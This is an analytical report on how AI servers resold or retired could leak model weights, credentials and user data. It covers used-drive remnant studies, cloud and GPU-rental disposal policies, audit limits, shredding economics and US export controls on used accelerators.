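### What better codebreaking could expose

A cryptographic erase leaves the encrypted data on the drive, so a buyer could copy it and wait for a way to decrypt it. Chandramouli and Hibbard explain that the protection is only as strong as the weaker of the key and the encryption method. The drives in these studies use AES, usually with 128-bit or 256-bit keys. Trying every 128-bit key would take 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, attempts. But a practical attack on AES itself could make every drive sold after a cryptographic erase readable, and the former owners could not get those drives back.

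Attacks on public-key methods such as RSA, which protect internet connections and digital signatures, would probably matter much less because drives encrypt their contents with AES. Some systems, however, use public-key methods to deliver keys to a drive. *Key Per IO* (Hibbard, 2023) describes an option to use RSA to protect the key that encrypts the data keys. Someone who broke RSA would still need both the drive and a recording of the messages that delivered the keys, because the drive does not keep the data keys once it loses power. The L.O.C.K. design includes ML-KEM, a newer method intended to withstand quantum computers, for delivering access keys.

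The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) reports that each company, while testing unreleased models, found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. It names no algorithms, so it does not show that drive encryption is affected.

A future attack on the encryption would matter most for data that stays sensitive for decades, such as medical records. After destroying the key, an owner with such records can also erase the flash blocks to remove the encrypted data. Wei and colleagues described a proposed design, SAFE, that does both and lets a laboratory take the drive apart to confirm that the blocks are empty.

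## What studies of second-hand equipment imply for AI servers

Researchers have been buying used drives and searching them for old data since the early 2000s, so there is some evidence of how often owners fail to erase drives before selling them. None of the published samples appears to come from AI servers, so any estimate for those has to start from drives out of home computers, office machines and older company servers.

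### Twenty years of buying used drives

Simson Garfinkel and Abhi Shelat, two graduate students at MIT, published the first well-known count of second-hand drives with data left on them in 2003. They had bought 158 drives for less than $1,000. MIT News' *MIT researchers uncover mountains of private data on discarded computers* reported that 129 of the drives worked and only 12 had been properly sanitized. On 28 of them, the previous owners had made little or no attempt to erase anything. One of these had apparently come from a cash machine in Illinois and still contained a year of transactions. Sellers had formatted about 60% of the drives, but this erased little. *New Directions in Disk Forensics* (Garfinkel, 2006) showed that the standard FORMAT command wrote to only 0.11% of a 10 GB drive.

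The failure rate in such a study depends heavily on what the researchers count. CBS News' *Haunted By Ghosts Of Hard Drives Past* reports that 69 of the 129 working drives (53%) had recoverable files and 49 (38%) had significant personal information. In the same sample, 91% of the drives lacked proper sanitization. The 53% figure is the most useful here because it is closest to the chance that a buyer finds something readable.

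Companies that sell erasure products have paid for some of the later studies, and alarming results help their sales. Blancco (2019), an erasure company, reported sensitive data on 42% of 159 drives from four countries, which it examined with the data recovery firm Ontrack. Recycling Today's *Blancco, Ontrack study examines hard drive data* reports that 66 drives held some data and 25 held personal data. Since 66 out of 159 is 42%, the headline figure seems to treat any leftover data as sensitive. The buyers also excluded drives wiped with Blancco's own products, according to StorageNewsletter's *Report From Ontrack and Blancco* (2019), which removed some well-erased drives from the sample and probably raised the share. Blancco's 2016 study found leftover data on 78% of 200 drives, according to Fortune's *People Leave a Scary Amount of Data on Hard Drives* (2016), but it covered only drives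 sold in the United States, so the two results do not establish an improvement.

Studies with other sponsors found similar amounts of data. The University of Hertfordshire examined 200 hard disks for Comparitech, a product-review website, and found data on 59%. Britain's data protection regulator hired the security company NCC Group to examine another 200. According to Cluley's *11% of second hand hard drives contain personal information, study reveals*, 11% had personal information and 37% had other information, for a total of 48%, while sellers had wiped 38%. The erasure company's 2019 total of 42% is lower than both totals, so its commercial interest seems to have affected how it described the data more than the count.

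| Study | Drives and where they came from | Share with data left | Paid for by |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT students, 2003 | 129 working drives, from eBay and used-computer sellers | 53% | Not an erasure company |
| UK regulator | 200, from auction sites and trade fairs | 48% | The regulator |
| Erasure company, 2016 | 200, from eBay and Craigslist | 78% | The erasure company |
| Erasure company, 2019 | 159, from eBay | 42% | The erasure company |
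| University of Hertfordshire, 2019 | 200, from online marketplaces, shops and auctions | 59% | A product-review website |
| Data recovery company, 2023 | 77 drives that it tried to read, bought online | 55% | A seller of recovery and destruction services |

The last row comes from Secure Data Recovery's *Hidden Danger of Unsanitized Hard Drives* (2023). The company bought 114 drives that sellers had listed as sanitized, set aside 37 that were damaged or encrypted, and recovered files from 42 of the remaining 77. The drives cost less than $10 on average and some dated from 1994, so they have little in common with a server's NVMe drives. But the result does show that a seller's claim to have sanitized a drive is unreliable.

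Work since 2024 has added few new counts of used devices that still hold data. Rapid7's *Out with the old, in with the new* (2025) describes a researcher who buys used smart devices every year for a training event and finds that at least 40–50% still have their old settings. Some came in batches from a single reseller and contained data from a business that was still operating. *Hey, Can We Go Thrift Shopping?* (Ruiz and Jois, 2026) proposes interviewing sellers about how they erased a device, then buying the device to check whether the erasure worked. Ruiz and Jois have not yet reported results.

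### Drives from company servers

Most of these drives probably came from homes and small offices. Craig Valli and Andrew Woodward of Edith Cowan University in Australia looked for drives from large organizations, so their samples are the closest match to drives from a data center. According to *Is Your Data Gone?* (2015), their 2007 study of 84 drives from large corporations found significant exposure of sensitive data on 23 of them (27%).

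*The 2008 Australian study of remnant data* (Valli and Woodward, 2012) describes a second round of 48 cases, mostly server drives from auctions. Some cases were complete sets of drives that had formed a single volume. One 1.8 TB set contained a chemical supplier's entire catalogue, ordering system and website. Four drives that cost just over $60 together had run the control systems of a mining company's processing plant and still held administrator passwords. Three others came from a firm that provided IT support to banks, and included network diagrams and remote login procedures.

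In another case, the seller had advertised a whole server from a pension fund as unable to boot. The researchers repaired it, put the original drives back, and got a login prompt. Those drives also contained administrator passwords and network details. An AI server that fails and is auctioned unrepaired could also carry its data to a buyer, since the owner may have been unable to start it to erase the drives.

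The 2008 study gives no overall failure rate. *Security and Privacy with Second-Hand Storage Devices* (Salehzadeh Niksirat, Korka and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a group of studies that includes it and puts the share of devices with recoverable data at around 60%, but that figure should not be treated as a measured rate for server drives. Valli and Woodward noticed that slightly more disks had been competently erased than in earlier years, and thought that companies might take more care with servers.

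Garfinkel's later work helps explain why organizations that are able to erase drives still fail to do so. He traced drives to their former owners and contacted 20 organizations. In five cases, the owner had trusted someone else to handle the data, such as a consultant who sold the drives after an upgrade. Three cases came from poor training and two from a lack of concern, one of them at a bankrupt software company. He could not establish a cause in seven other cases. Dealers were also inconsistent. One supplied 18 properly cleared drives and seven that still held data, so a buyer who tested only the first few could easily have concluded that the dealer erased everything.

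More recent evidence from companies is mainly self-reported by managers. Resource Recycling (2026) describes a Blancco survey of 1,460 managers at large, regulated organizations. Among the 38% whose organizations had a data leak in the past year, 32% (about 12% of all respondents) blamed redeployed drives or devices. "Redeployed" may include equipment that stayed inside the company, so the figure is not a rate of leaks through resale. Only 23% used certified erasure, Blancco's preferred method, for data-center equipment, while 19% used uncertified overwriting tools. Again, the erasure company chose the questions and decided what counts as good practice.

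### No known case from an AI company

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public report of anyone finding an AI company's weights, training data or credentials on resold hardware. The nearest cases involve other technology companies. IT Brew's *The corporate secrets being sold alongside 50 million used IT assets* (2024) describes how Matthew Bryant, a security engineer at Snap, searched for such cases systematically. He collected 50 million listings from eBay, the Chinese marketplace Xianyu and similar sites, along with about 250 million photographs. He then used a set of cheap iPhones to read text in the photographs, because a label or barcode can identify a device's former owner even when the seller doesn't know who it was.

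Bryant's purchases included a backup device from an Apple office clearance sale. It contained internal credentials, emails, bank account information and passport scans. He also bought a hard drive from Foxconn, which makes Apple's products. Someone had tried to destroy it by drilling a hole in it but missed the disk inside, so factory credentials were still readable. The resellers apparently did not know what they were selling. Apple asked for both devices back.

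The same method would probably work on AI equipment, since companies put inventory labels on servers and sellers photograph them. Valli and Woodward noticed that sellers advertised drives as coming from banks or mining companies. Garfinkel showed that a buyer could also match drives after purchase, using software that looked for credit card numbers appearing on more than one drive. It identified two drives from the same medical center. Someone with unlabeled NVMe drives could similarly compare job names or server names to find the pieces of one checkpoint.

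The lack of AI cases is weak evidence that the industry erases its equipment well. In 2006, Garfinkel knew of roughly a dozen documented cases of people finding sensitive data on used computers. He suggested three possible explanations for why there were so few: owners clear most systems properly, leaks are too common to be news, or owners fail to clear systems and few buyers notice. Only 33 of the 176 working drives he bought had been properly cleared, which counts against the first explanation.

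A survey of buyers supports the third explanation. Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues questioned 46 people who had bought used storage devices through a large Swiss marketplace. Nearly a third had not checked for old data, 70% had formatted the device, and none seemed to have used forensic tools. The sample is small and limited to ordinary consumers, but a company that buys a GPU server has even less reason to look for old data, because it wants the computing power.

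Buyers who do look may not recognize a file such as a checkpoint shard. Those who recognize it may still keep quiet because they fear legal trouble, have returned the drive to an owner who prefers silence, or want to use the data. There have also been few opportunities to find such data so far, because many AI servers are still in service and some of the largest known offers of used ones list no drives.

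A rough calculation shows how little the silence proves. Suppose that 100 readable drives from AI servers have already reached buyers. If one buyer in 20 searches the drive, one searcher in five recognizes the contents, and one of those in five makes the find public, the expected number of public reports is:

100 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.2

If the expected number of reports is 0.2, the chance of seeing none is about 82%. The inputs behind this estimate are assumptions that nobody has measured for AI equipment. With 10,000 readable drives and the other inputs unchanged, the expected number would be 20, so the absence of reports is reasonable evidence against leaks on a very large scale.

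### How far the old failure rates carry over

A failure rate of around 50% would be far too high an estimate for most AI clusters, partly because of encryption. TechRadar's *Millions of deleted files recovered in hard drives purchased online* reports that only one of the first 100 drives in the data recovery company's study was encrypted. Another researcher bought 85 donated computers, phones and storage devices, and none of the hard drives was encrypted, according to Rapid7's *Buy one device, get data free* (2019). The self-encrypting data drives in a DGX H100 are better protected if the owner has turned on locking, and cryptographic erase makes them much quicker to sanitize than older disks.

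AI companies are also more likely to pay professionals to erase or destroy drives. This helps, but it can fail. After Morgan Stanley hired a moving company to retire its equipment, unwiped devices with customers' data ended up on an auction site.

Many data-center drives never reach a buyer. In the Blancco survey, managers said that 44% of the data-center equipment they destroyed still worked, at an average age of about three years and eight months. Horizon Technology's *HDD reuse and the circularity gap* summarizes a study of more than 117,000 drives, which found that far more company drives are fit for reuse than are reused. Studies of used drives miss the destroyed ones because researchers can buy only what is for sale. Their results therefore overstate the share of all retired drives that leak data, even if they are accurate for drives on sale. When a whole cluster is sold with its storage,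 however, the leak rate among drives on sale is the relevant one.

The concern about AI servers stems more from the number of drives and the value of their data than from carelessness. A family selling a computer has one or two drives to erase, while the owner of a large AI cluster has thousands, and even a very reliable process will miss some of them. Each missed drive can also do far more harm than one from a home computer, which exposes a single household. A mirrored drive from an inference server could contain a complete model, and Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues point out that a company's storage device can hold records about millions of users.

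### An estimate for a large cluster

The expected number of readable drives in a sale can be written as a product:

expected readable drives = servers × drives per server × share missed × share readable

"Share missed" is the share of drives that leave with their data still on them, and "share readable" is the share of those that a buyer could read without needing a key they lack. The table uses assumed values for both because nobody has published measurements for AI servers. A cluster with 1,200 servers, the number of GPU servers in the eBay listing, would have 9,600 data drives if each server had eight. The example takes only the number of servers from the listing, which may not have included any drives.

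| Share missed | If all missed drives are readable | If half are readable | If one in ten is readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 1% | 96 | 48 | 10 |

Two boot drives per server would raise each figure by a quarter. The owner would have to miss fewer than one drive in 9,600 to bring the expected number of missed drives below one. For a 95% chance of missing none, the rate would have to be about one in 190,000, assuming misses are independent.

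However, misses are unlikely to be independent. A script that skips one model of drive, or a technician who overlooks a row of racks, affects many drives at once. If an error leaves 10% of the drives unerased in one cluster out of ten, the average miss rate is 1%, the same as if every cluster missed one drive in 100. But all 960 unerased drives would come from one owner, and the other nine owners would sell none.

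What a buyer could do with the missed drives also depends on whether they come from the same servers. If 96 missed drives are scattered over 96 servers, each may hold only every eighth slice of a striped file. If the same 96 drives make up the full sets from 12 servers, the buyer gets 12 complete volumes, any of which could contain a whole model. An owner who wants to limit the damage should therefore look first for servers that missed erasure entirely.

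Spot checks can reduce the uncertainty, but they require reading more drives than many owners might expect. If 96 of 9,600 drives still held data, a random sample of about 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only ten did, the owner would need to read about 2,500 drives, roughly a quarter of the total, to have the same chance. Checking a few dozen drives can expose a process that fails often, but it cannot distinguish a 0.1% miss rate from a 1% one.

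### How the value of leaked data changes with age

A server's age is a poor guide to the age of its data. Operators still rent out A100s, which were released in 2020, and a server with these chips could run newly released AI models until the day the server is retired. The chemical supplier's drives in the Australian study held files less than three weeks old. A large drive can also hold a forgotten checkpoint from years earlier.

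Weights probably lose commercial value fastest, because some developers publish models that anyone can download. If the best of these are about three months behind the best closed models, someone who buys a drive with a leading model on it could legally download an equally capable one for free within that time. Storage, auction and shipping could take up most of those three months before the buyer connects the drive.

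The three-month gap is an assumption, and a closed model could stay ahead for longer at a particular task. Laboratories also have stronger unreleased models, whose weights would stay valuable for longer. Even an outdated model could help an attacker if the developer still offers it to customers, because anyone with the weights can test ways around its safeguards in private. Its architecture may also reveal methods that competitors have not yet worked out.

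A leaked credential remains fully usable until it expires or the owner revokes it. Some access tokens last only hours, but an administrator password may stay the same for years, and the owner won't know to change it if nobody notices that the drive is missing. An old boot drive with a working password could therefore lead to more damage than a newer one holding only expired tokens.

How long training data stays valuable or sensitive depends on its content. Text from public web pages is never worth much to someone who finds it, since anyone can collect it. A dataset that experts wrote for a particular purpose may help competitors for several years. Medical records used for fine-tuning stay sensitive for as long as the patients live, and sometimes longer if they reveal something about relatives.

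Users' data lasts in the same way, and some of it may become easier to read. A key-value cache is of little use without the weights of the model that produced it. If the developer later publishes those weights, anyone who kept the drive could use them to recover users' prompts from the cache.

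## Disposal policies of clouds, GPU-rental companies and AI laboratories

The share of drives that an owner fails to erase depends partly on the owner's disposal rules. Amazon, Google and Microsoft publish some of their rules, mostly in security documents and sustainability reports. The practices of GPU-rental companies and AI laboratories are harder to establish, even though a laboratory's most valuable weights are often on rented machines.

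### Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS) requires staff to destroy storage media, or sanitize it by a technique in NIST SP 800-88, before it leaves a data center. A sanitized drive can therefore leave intact. The rule does not specify a level of sanitization, so it does not show how thoroughly AWS erases flash drives.

Encryption protects some of the data before retirement. AWS says a separate hardware module encrypts everything a customer writes to the local NVMe drives of a rented server. Each customer and each volume has its own key, which never leaves the module. The module destroys the key when the customer stops or ends the rental, and customers cannot turn the encryption off. If a technician later forgot to erase one of these drives, a buyer should find only encrypted data whose keys had been destroyed. This also avoids relying on the drive's own firmware, where Meijer and van Gastel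 found many mistakes.

Amazon says it sanitizes "all data-storing media" in retired AWS racks before sending them to regional hubs, where technicians take them apart and test the pieces. That should include the small drive inside a switch, though Amazon does not list the parts it counts. It prioritizes GPUs, memory modules, power supplies, switches and Nitro cards, which do much the same job as DPUs, for reuse. Most of the parts that pass go back to its data centers, but Amazon also sells some used equipment.

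In December 2024, Resource Recycling reported that AWS had reused, resold or recycled more than 99% of its "functional, sanitized and retired" racks. The percentage counts only racks that AWS had already sanitized, so it does not measure how often sanitization fails.

Outside auditors check AWS against more than 2,600 requirements a year. Depending on the certification, they may interview employees about media disposal and may watch camera recordings. This is reasonable evidence that staff know the procedure, but trying to read data from a sample of retired drives would be better evidence that it works.

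### Google

In 2024, Google recovered about 8.8 million parts from retired data-center hardware, including more than 3 million hard drives that it wiped and reused or sold. The drive count does not separate the drives Google reused from those it sold.

Google took more than 7.5 million parts for its own use in 2025 and sold 2.6 million that it did not need, bringing its sales since 2015 to more than 54 million (Daoud, 2026, *What Google's latest report means for ITAD*). Daoud, an analyst who follows the ITAD industry, would like future reports to cover how Google tracks parts after they leave its custody. Without such tracking, Google would struggle to recall a batch of drives if it later found a fault in its erasure process.

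In *The future of media sanitization at Google*, Pescitelli (2025) announced that Google would start moving from overwriting to cryptographic erase in November 2025. Pescitelli, who directs information security for Google's data centers, explained that drives had become too large and complex for the overwriting process Google had used for nearly two decades. Google destroyed every drive that failed its check after overwriting, a significant number each year.

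Cryptographic erase should help with those failures, because if Google keeps a key outside the drive, it can presumably delete the key even when the drive no longer responds. But Google has to be sure no other copy of the key exists. According to Pescitelli, Google encrypts user data in several layers and uses independent checks to confirm that it has deleted the keys. One surviving key should therefore not be enough to read a drive.

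Google makes this promise about user data. It probably treats checkpoints of its own Gemini models at least as carefully, but the announcement does not mention them.

In an older, undated article, Google described a multi-step process for destroying hard drives that it cannot resell. One step pushes a steel piston through the middle of the drive and bends its platters, but the other steps would matter more for a flash drive.

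### Microsoft

Microsoft appears to shred more of its drives than Google does, though Microsoft's documents are not entirely clear on this. Microsoft tags and records every server and network device in its data centers, and it clears, purges or destroys storage media before disposal. Two employees must supervise any media that leaves the secured area. Staff must destroy some classes of equipment onsite.

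According to Microsoft's *Circularity in Action* (2025), workers at six "Circular Centers" remove the valuable parts of retired servers and test them. Microsoft reuses what it can, sells other working parts to third parties, and gives some servers to schools and training centers. It shreds components that it cannot reuse or recycle, "such as those from data-bearing devices". This could mean that Microsoft shreds every drive, or only the drives it has no use for. A separate Microsoft account of a recycling project describes sanitizing and then shredding the data-carrying parts of retired hard disks, which makes the first reading more likely for hard disks.

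A whole drive can leave Microsoft only if it fails, in which case Microsoft may return it to the manufacturer for repair or replacement after securely erasing or destroying it. Microsoft says it completely overwrites the data first. A drive that no longer accepts commands can't be overwritten, so Microsoft presumably destroys those drives.

Microsoft's *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026) gives a 92% reuse and recycling rate for servers and parts in fiscal 2025. This rate does not show how many drives Microsoft sells, because Microsoft recycles its shredded drives, and a shredded drive can raise the rate as much as a resold one.

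### Meta and Oracle

Meta reuses working parts such as memory modules in its own racks and seeks outside buyers for others, according to its *2025 Sustainability Report*. The passage on retired hardware does not specify whether Meta sells drives. This omission matters more for Meta than for most companies that train models, because Meta owns many of the data centers where its models run and has to dispose of the equipment in them itself.

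Oracle's *Data Security* names a Media Sanitization and Disposal Policy but gives none of its requirements. Oracle's policy on encrypting stored data covers "laptops, devices, and removable media", but it is unclear whether "devices" includes the local drives of a GPU server that Oracle rents out.

### Bare-metal rental

GPU-rental companies often rent out bare-metal servers, on which the customer's operating system runs directly on the hardware. Most cloud customers instead get a virtual machine, which a program called a hypervisor keeps separate from the physical server. The provider can conveniently use the hypervisor to encrypt whatever a customer writes to a drive. On a bare-metal server, the provider needs separate hardware to encrypt the data, or has to rely on the drive or the customer to do it.

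CoreWeave runs its clusters without hypervisors and puts a BlueField-3 DPU in each bare-metal server. SemiAnalysis, which reviews GPU-rental companies, explains that these DPUs do work a hypervisor would normally do, including encryption. That encryption may cover network traffic rather than local drives.

Bare-metal rental sometimes leaves encryption to the customer. CoreWeave tells customers that the available encryption and their responsibilities depend on the storage product. Its AI Object Storage encrypts data at rest, including in the cache it keeps on GPU servers. Files that a customer's program writes directly to a server's local drives may not get the same protection, so a laboratory that keeps checkpoints there would be safer encrypting them itself.

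Customers can delete their files before a rental ends, but they lose access to the drives when it ends, so only the provider can erase a whole drive afterwards. CoreWeave gives each server in its Kubernetes service to one customer at a time. This stops two customers from using a server at once, but it does not remove files left by the previous customer.

Data can also leak during repairs. SemiAnalysis describes repaired CoreWeave servers waiting in a queue before they join another cluster. If a server breaks during a rental, the customer cannot delete anything on it and may never regain access to it. The provider then has to erase the server and any drive a technician removed.

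*Data privacy concerns*, part of the documentation for the widely used open-source cloud system OpenStack, advises operators to record and verify every sanitization, test their erasing equipment, and destroy media they cannot sanitize. It lists bare-metal servers as a separate item to address. Operators can run OpenStack without following this guidance, so it is not evidence of what rental companies do.

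It is unclear what CoreWeave does with drives at the end of their life, or whether three competitors, Lambda, Crusoe and Nebius, encrypt local drives by default or sell retired ones. Independent reviews do not yet provide this information. SemiAnalysis tests the security of GPU-rental companies and offers a free tool that compares the software on a rented machine with versions that have known flaws. A customer can run that check in minutes on a working server, but cannot test today how the provider will treat the server's drives in three years.

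### What a certificate requires

Providers often answer questions about disposal by citing a certificate. The two most common are ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and SOC 2, under which an accounting firm examines and reports on a service company's controls.

ISO 27001's control on disposal, A.7.14, requires an organization to verify that equipment with storage media is free of sensitive data before disposing of or reusing it, according to Global Micro's *What is A.7.14 Secure Disposal or Re-use of Equipment?* Global Micro, which sells IT services, suggests meeting the requirement with Microsoft's tools for managing office computers. Companies with 50 laptops or 50,000 GPUs can therefore hold the same certificate while following very different disposal procedures. The certificate also applies only to the sites and services it names.

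*Data Center Industry*, a page by a drive-destruction company, identifies CC6.5 as the relevant SOC 2 criterion. Under CC6.5, an organization should keep protecting its equipment until nobody can recover the data on it, but it can choose the method. A Type II report covers how the controls worked over several months, so it is stronger evidence than a Type I report, which covers a single date.

CoreWeave has a SOC 2 Type II report for its bare-metal and Kubernetes services. Every SOC 2 report on security covers criterion CC6.5, which includes media disposal, so an auditor has presumably looked at how CoreWeave disposes of media. Companies normally show the full report only to customers who agree to keep it confidential, so the public does not learn how CoreWeave erases drives, how often erasure fails, or whether the auditor examined any retired GPU servers.

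An auditor can also miss a real problem, because auditors work from samples. Suppose a company fails to erase one drive in 100 and the auditor picks 25 disposals at random:

chance of picking at least one failure = 1 − 0.99^25 ≈ 22%

Even then, the auditor would notice the failure only if it showed up in the paperwork. These examinations are a good way to find companies that have no disposal process, but a poor way to measure how well an existing process works.

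### Who is responsible in a rented cluster

Several parties can have a claim on a rented cluster, and each controls something different. Typically, a laboratory rents the servers for several years from a cloud or rental company, which bought them with borrowed money.

| Party | What it controls | How its mistake could cause a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | What its programs write to local drives, and any keys it holds | It leaves unencrypted checkpoints or passwords on the drives |
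| Cloud or rental company | Repairs, erasure and sale | It sells or returns a drive without erasing it |
| Lender | Normally nothing, but possibly the whole cluster after a default | It sells the cluster after the staff who could erase it have left |
| ITAD firm | The drives after the owner hands them over | It issues a certificate for a drive it did not erase |

The laboratory has the most to lose from leaked weights, but once its lease ends it has little control over the drives, and the provider that does control them may not know what they hold. A contract can help by requiring a list of serial numbers and a certificate for every drive that held the laboratory's data. Destruction companies already sell such records. *Data Center Industry* advertises separate certificates for each tenant and a capacity of more than 5,000 drives a day, enough to shred the 9,600 data drives of a 1,200-server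 cluster in two days.

Responsibility for disposal can pass through more than one company. Upsun's *Data deletion* gives an example from web hosting. Upsun rents its storage from larger providers and relies on them to wipe each volume before reuse and to destroy old media. It also encrypts volumes itself and destroys the key when it gives one up, although some projects at one location, FR-3, are on unencrypted volumes. Upsun's customers therefore depend on providers they may never have dealt with. People who use an AI laboratory's chatbot are in much the same position when the laboratory rents its servers.

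A laboratory can regain some control over its data by encrypting it. If the laboratory keeps the keys outside the cluster and leaves no copy on a boot drive, it can delete them when the lease ends, and neither a careless provider nor a lender could then expose the data. CoreWeave supports customer-managed keys, but only for some services.

It is unclear what OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI require of their providers when drives are retired, or how they dispose of drives they own. Google DeepMind is probably covered by Google's own rules, since Google owns it and runs its data centers.

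RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the best-known public study of how to protect weights, sorts defenses into five security levels and includes physical access to systems among the ways an attacker could steal a model. One of its main recommendations is to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems. That would also make disposal easier, because fewer drives would ever hold a model. A cluster that caches checkpoints on every server's local drives makes disposal harder, because any of those drives may have held model weights.

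### The published policies side by side

A company marked "not established" in the table may still have a policy. Many of these rules may be in contracts or audit reports that only customers can read.

| Operator | Encrypted by default? | May a whole drive leave? | What the operator destroys | What it sells | Outside checks on disposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes, on the local NVMe drives of rented servers | Yes, after sanitization | Media that it does not sanitize | Some used equipment; unclear whether this includes drives | Auditors may question staff about media disposal |
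| Google | Yes, for user data | Yes, after sanitization | Hard drives that it cannot resell | Surplus parts, including hard drives | Not established |
| Microsoft | Not established for local drives | Yes, at least when a failed drive goes back to its maker | Data-carrying parts of retired hard disks | Working parts that it does not need; unclear whether this includes drives | Not established |
| Meta | Not established | Not established | Not established | Some parts; unclear whether this includes drives | Not established |
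| Oracle | Not established for server drives | Policy named, requirements not given | Policy named, requirements not given | Not established | Not established |
| CoreWeave | Depends on the storage product | Not established | Not established | Not established | SOC 2 Type II report, not public |

Google's environmental report mentions an outside audit of how much waste the company keeps out of landfill, but the audit does not test whether Google erased its drives.

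The three largest clouds all release at least some drives intact. Amazon's policy gives the most protection to a customer who rents a GPU server, because the keys to the local drives are destroyed automatically when each rental ends. This judgment relies on Amazon's own description of its design, and the other companies may do something similar but describe it less clearly.

### Shredding or reusing the drives

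An owner who shreds every drive does not need to erase them, but loses their resale value. Reconext, a company that processes used data-center drives for resale, puts that value at $25 to $55 per drive, or $250 to $550 for the ten drives in an eight-GPU server. Eight used 40 GB A100s would bring in $15,200 at the $1,900 each that Cao and colleagues found. The lost drive sales would therefore equal 2–4% of the value of the GPUs.

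That probably understates the loss for AI servers, because Reconext's range covers hard disks as well as flash drives, and flash drives have become much more expensive since late 2025. If each large NVMe drive sold for an assumed $500, the owner would give up $5,000 on the ten, a third of what the GPUs are worth.

Whether that is worth it depends on how likely an erased drive is to leak and how much harm a leak would do. Leaving aside the cost of the shredding itself, an owner should shred a drive when

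cost of a leak > resale value of the drive ÷ chance that the drive leaks after erasure

Reconext, which sells drive-wiping services, reports that fewer than 0.01% of the drives it wipes still hold data afterwards. At a rate of 0.01%, about 140 of the more than 1.4 million drives it processes each year would still hold data. The table shows how much a leak would have to cost before shredding made sense, both at Reconext's rate and for a much less reliable process, assuming that one in 100 drives that still hold data reaches a buyer who reads and misuses the data.

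| Resale value of the drive | Erasure fails on 0.01% of drives | Erasure fails on 1% of drives |
|---|---|---|
| $55 | $55 million | $550,000 |
| $500 | $500 million | $5 million |

On these assumptions, an owner with a reliable process has little reason to shred drives that held cached web pages or a model that anyone can download. There is more reason to shred a mirrored drive from an inference server that ran a secret model, because losing the weights could plausibly cost more than $55 million. The right-hand column is the relevant one for an owner who does not know how often its process fails.

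Technicians can also overlook a drive as easily under a shredding policy as under an erasing policy, a limit that the calculation leaves out. Only encryption protects the data on an overlooked drive.

The argument for reuse is partly environmental. The Open Compute Project points out that shredding a drive creates electronic waste, can release toxic heavy metals, and wastes a device whose manufacture caused substantial emissions. Reconext says its work avoids about 14,100 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, or roughly 10 kg per drive. At that rate, reusing ten drives would save about 100 kg, which is what an AI server drawing 10 kW from a grid that emits 0.4 kg per kilowatt-hour causes in about 25 hours. Reusing a large flash drive probably saves more than the average, but the saving for a single AI server is still likely to be small compared with the emissions from its electricity.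 The total saving is substantial across the millions of drives that the largest clouds retire.

Rare earth metals are a weaker reason to reuse the drives in GPU servers. Pescitelli mentions recovering neodymium magnets as a benefit of Google's new approach, but those magnets are in hard disks, and NVMe drives have no moving parts. Owners can also recover the metals without keeping the drive whole. Microsoft and its partners did this in a project that shredded the parts that held data, then processed about 50,000 pounds (23 tonnes) of old hard disks and other materials.

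Owners with enough other servers can get most of the environmental benefit by reusing drives internally instead of selling them. *Amazon's AWS hardware reuse is measured* (Daoud, 2026) reports that Amazon has avoided buying more than a million new hard drives since 2023 by moving working drives from aging racks into fewer machines. If Amazon failed to erase one of those drives properly, the old data would remain in its own data centers, where the company could still find and correct the mistake. A laboratory or rental company that is closing its only cluster can't reuse drives this way and has to sell or destroy them.

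## Where resale meets export-control diversion

A company that sells used accelerators has to consider where they will go as well as what is on the drives. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted exports of advanced chips since October 2022 because of their military uses, mainly in China. The controls apply long after the first sale, so a dealer in another country can violate them by reselling a server that its original owner retired years earlier.

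### Which used equipment needs a license

The Bureau of Industry and Security sorts controlled goods into numbered classes. Three matter most for AI hardware, according to its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Class 3A090.a covers advanced chips, 4A090.a covers computers that contain them, and 5A992.z covers some AI servers.

Whether a chip belongs in 3A090.a depends on its performance. BIS multiplies the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. It calls the result total processing performance (TPP), and the main threshold is 4,800. NVIDIA's published speeds for 16-bit arithmetic give these results:

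V100: 125 × 16 = 2,000
A100: 312 × 16 ≈ 5,000
H100: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The A100 is therefore just above the threshold, and the H100 is far above it. The V100s that Cao and colleagues bought are below it, but selling them to a sanctioned buyer can still be illegal.

Age and wear don't affect this calculation, so a used or refurbished A100 needs the same license as a new one. But a server sold without its accelerators normally falls outside these classes, as does a loose drive.

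The license requirement covers sales to China, Russia and other countries that BIS considers a security concern, including several in the Middle East. It also covers sales to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, even if their data center is somewhere else. BIS can still approve these sales.

### Re-export and sales within a country

US rules distinguish between exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which change the user or use of the goods without moving them across a border. A dealer in Singapore who ships a used H100 server to Hong Kong is re-exporting it and needs a US license, even if the dealer has no other connection with the United States.

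In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the license requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion." Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies the requirement to exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. Recipients with headquarters or a parent company in the United States are exempt if the parties meet certain reporting requirements.

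A US cloud company can therefore still send older GPUs to its own data center in Malaysia without a license. If it later sells them to a Malaysian dealer, that sale seems to need a license, because the dealer does not qualify for the exemption. The dealer would need another license to resell them within Malaysia. Local sales of used servers that previously required no US paperwork may now each require a license.

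The rule took effect on November 19. *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* (Amir, 2026) describes a reseller that was offering the servers to Russian buyers and was worried about the rule. Shipping the servers to Russia already required a license, but the rule also gives BIS control over any sale that takes place while they are still in Malaysia.

The same rule restricts renting computing power to Chinese companies from data centers abroad, which earlier rules mostly allowed. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limit is a total TPP of 12 million across a data center or a group of linked ones, or about 760 H100s or 2,400 A100s. The control also applies when the use changes after export, and to owners who took no part in the export. Anyone who installed the 9,600-GPU eBay cluster outside the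 United States would need a license before renting more than a quarter of it to Chinese companies.

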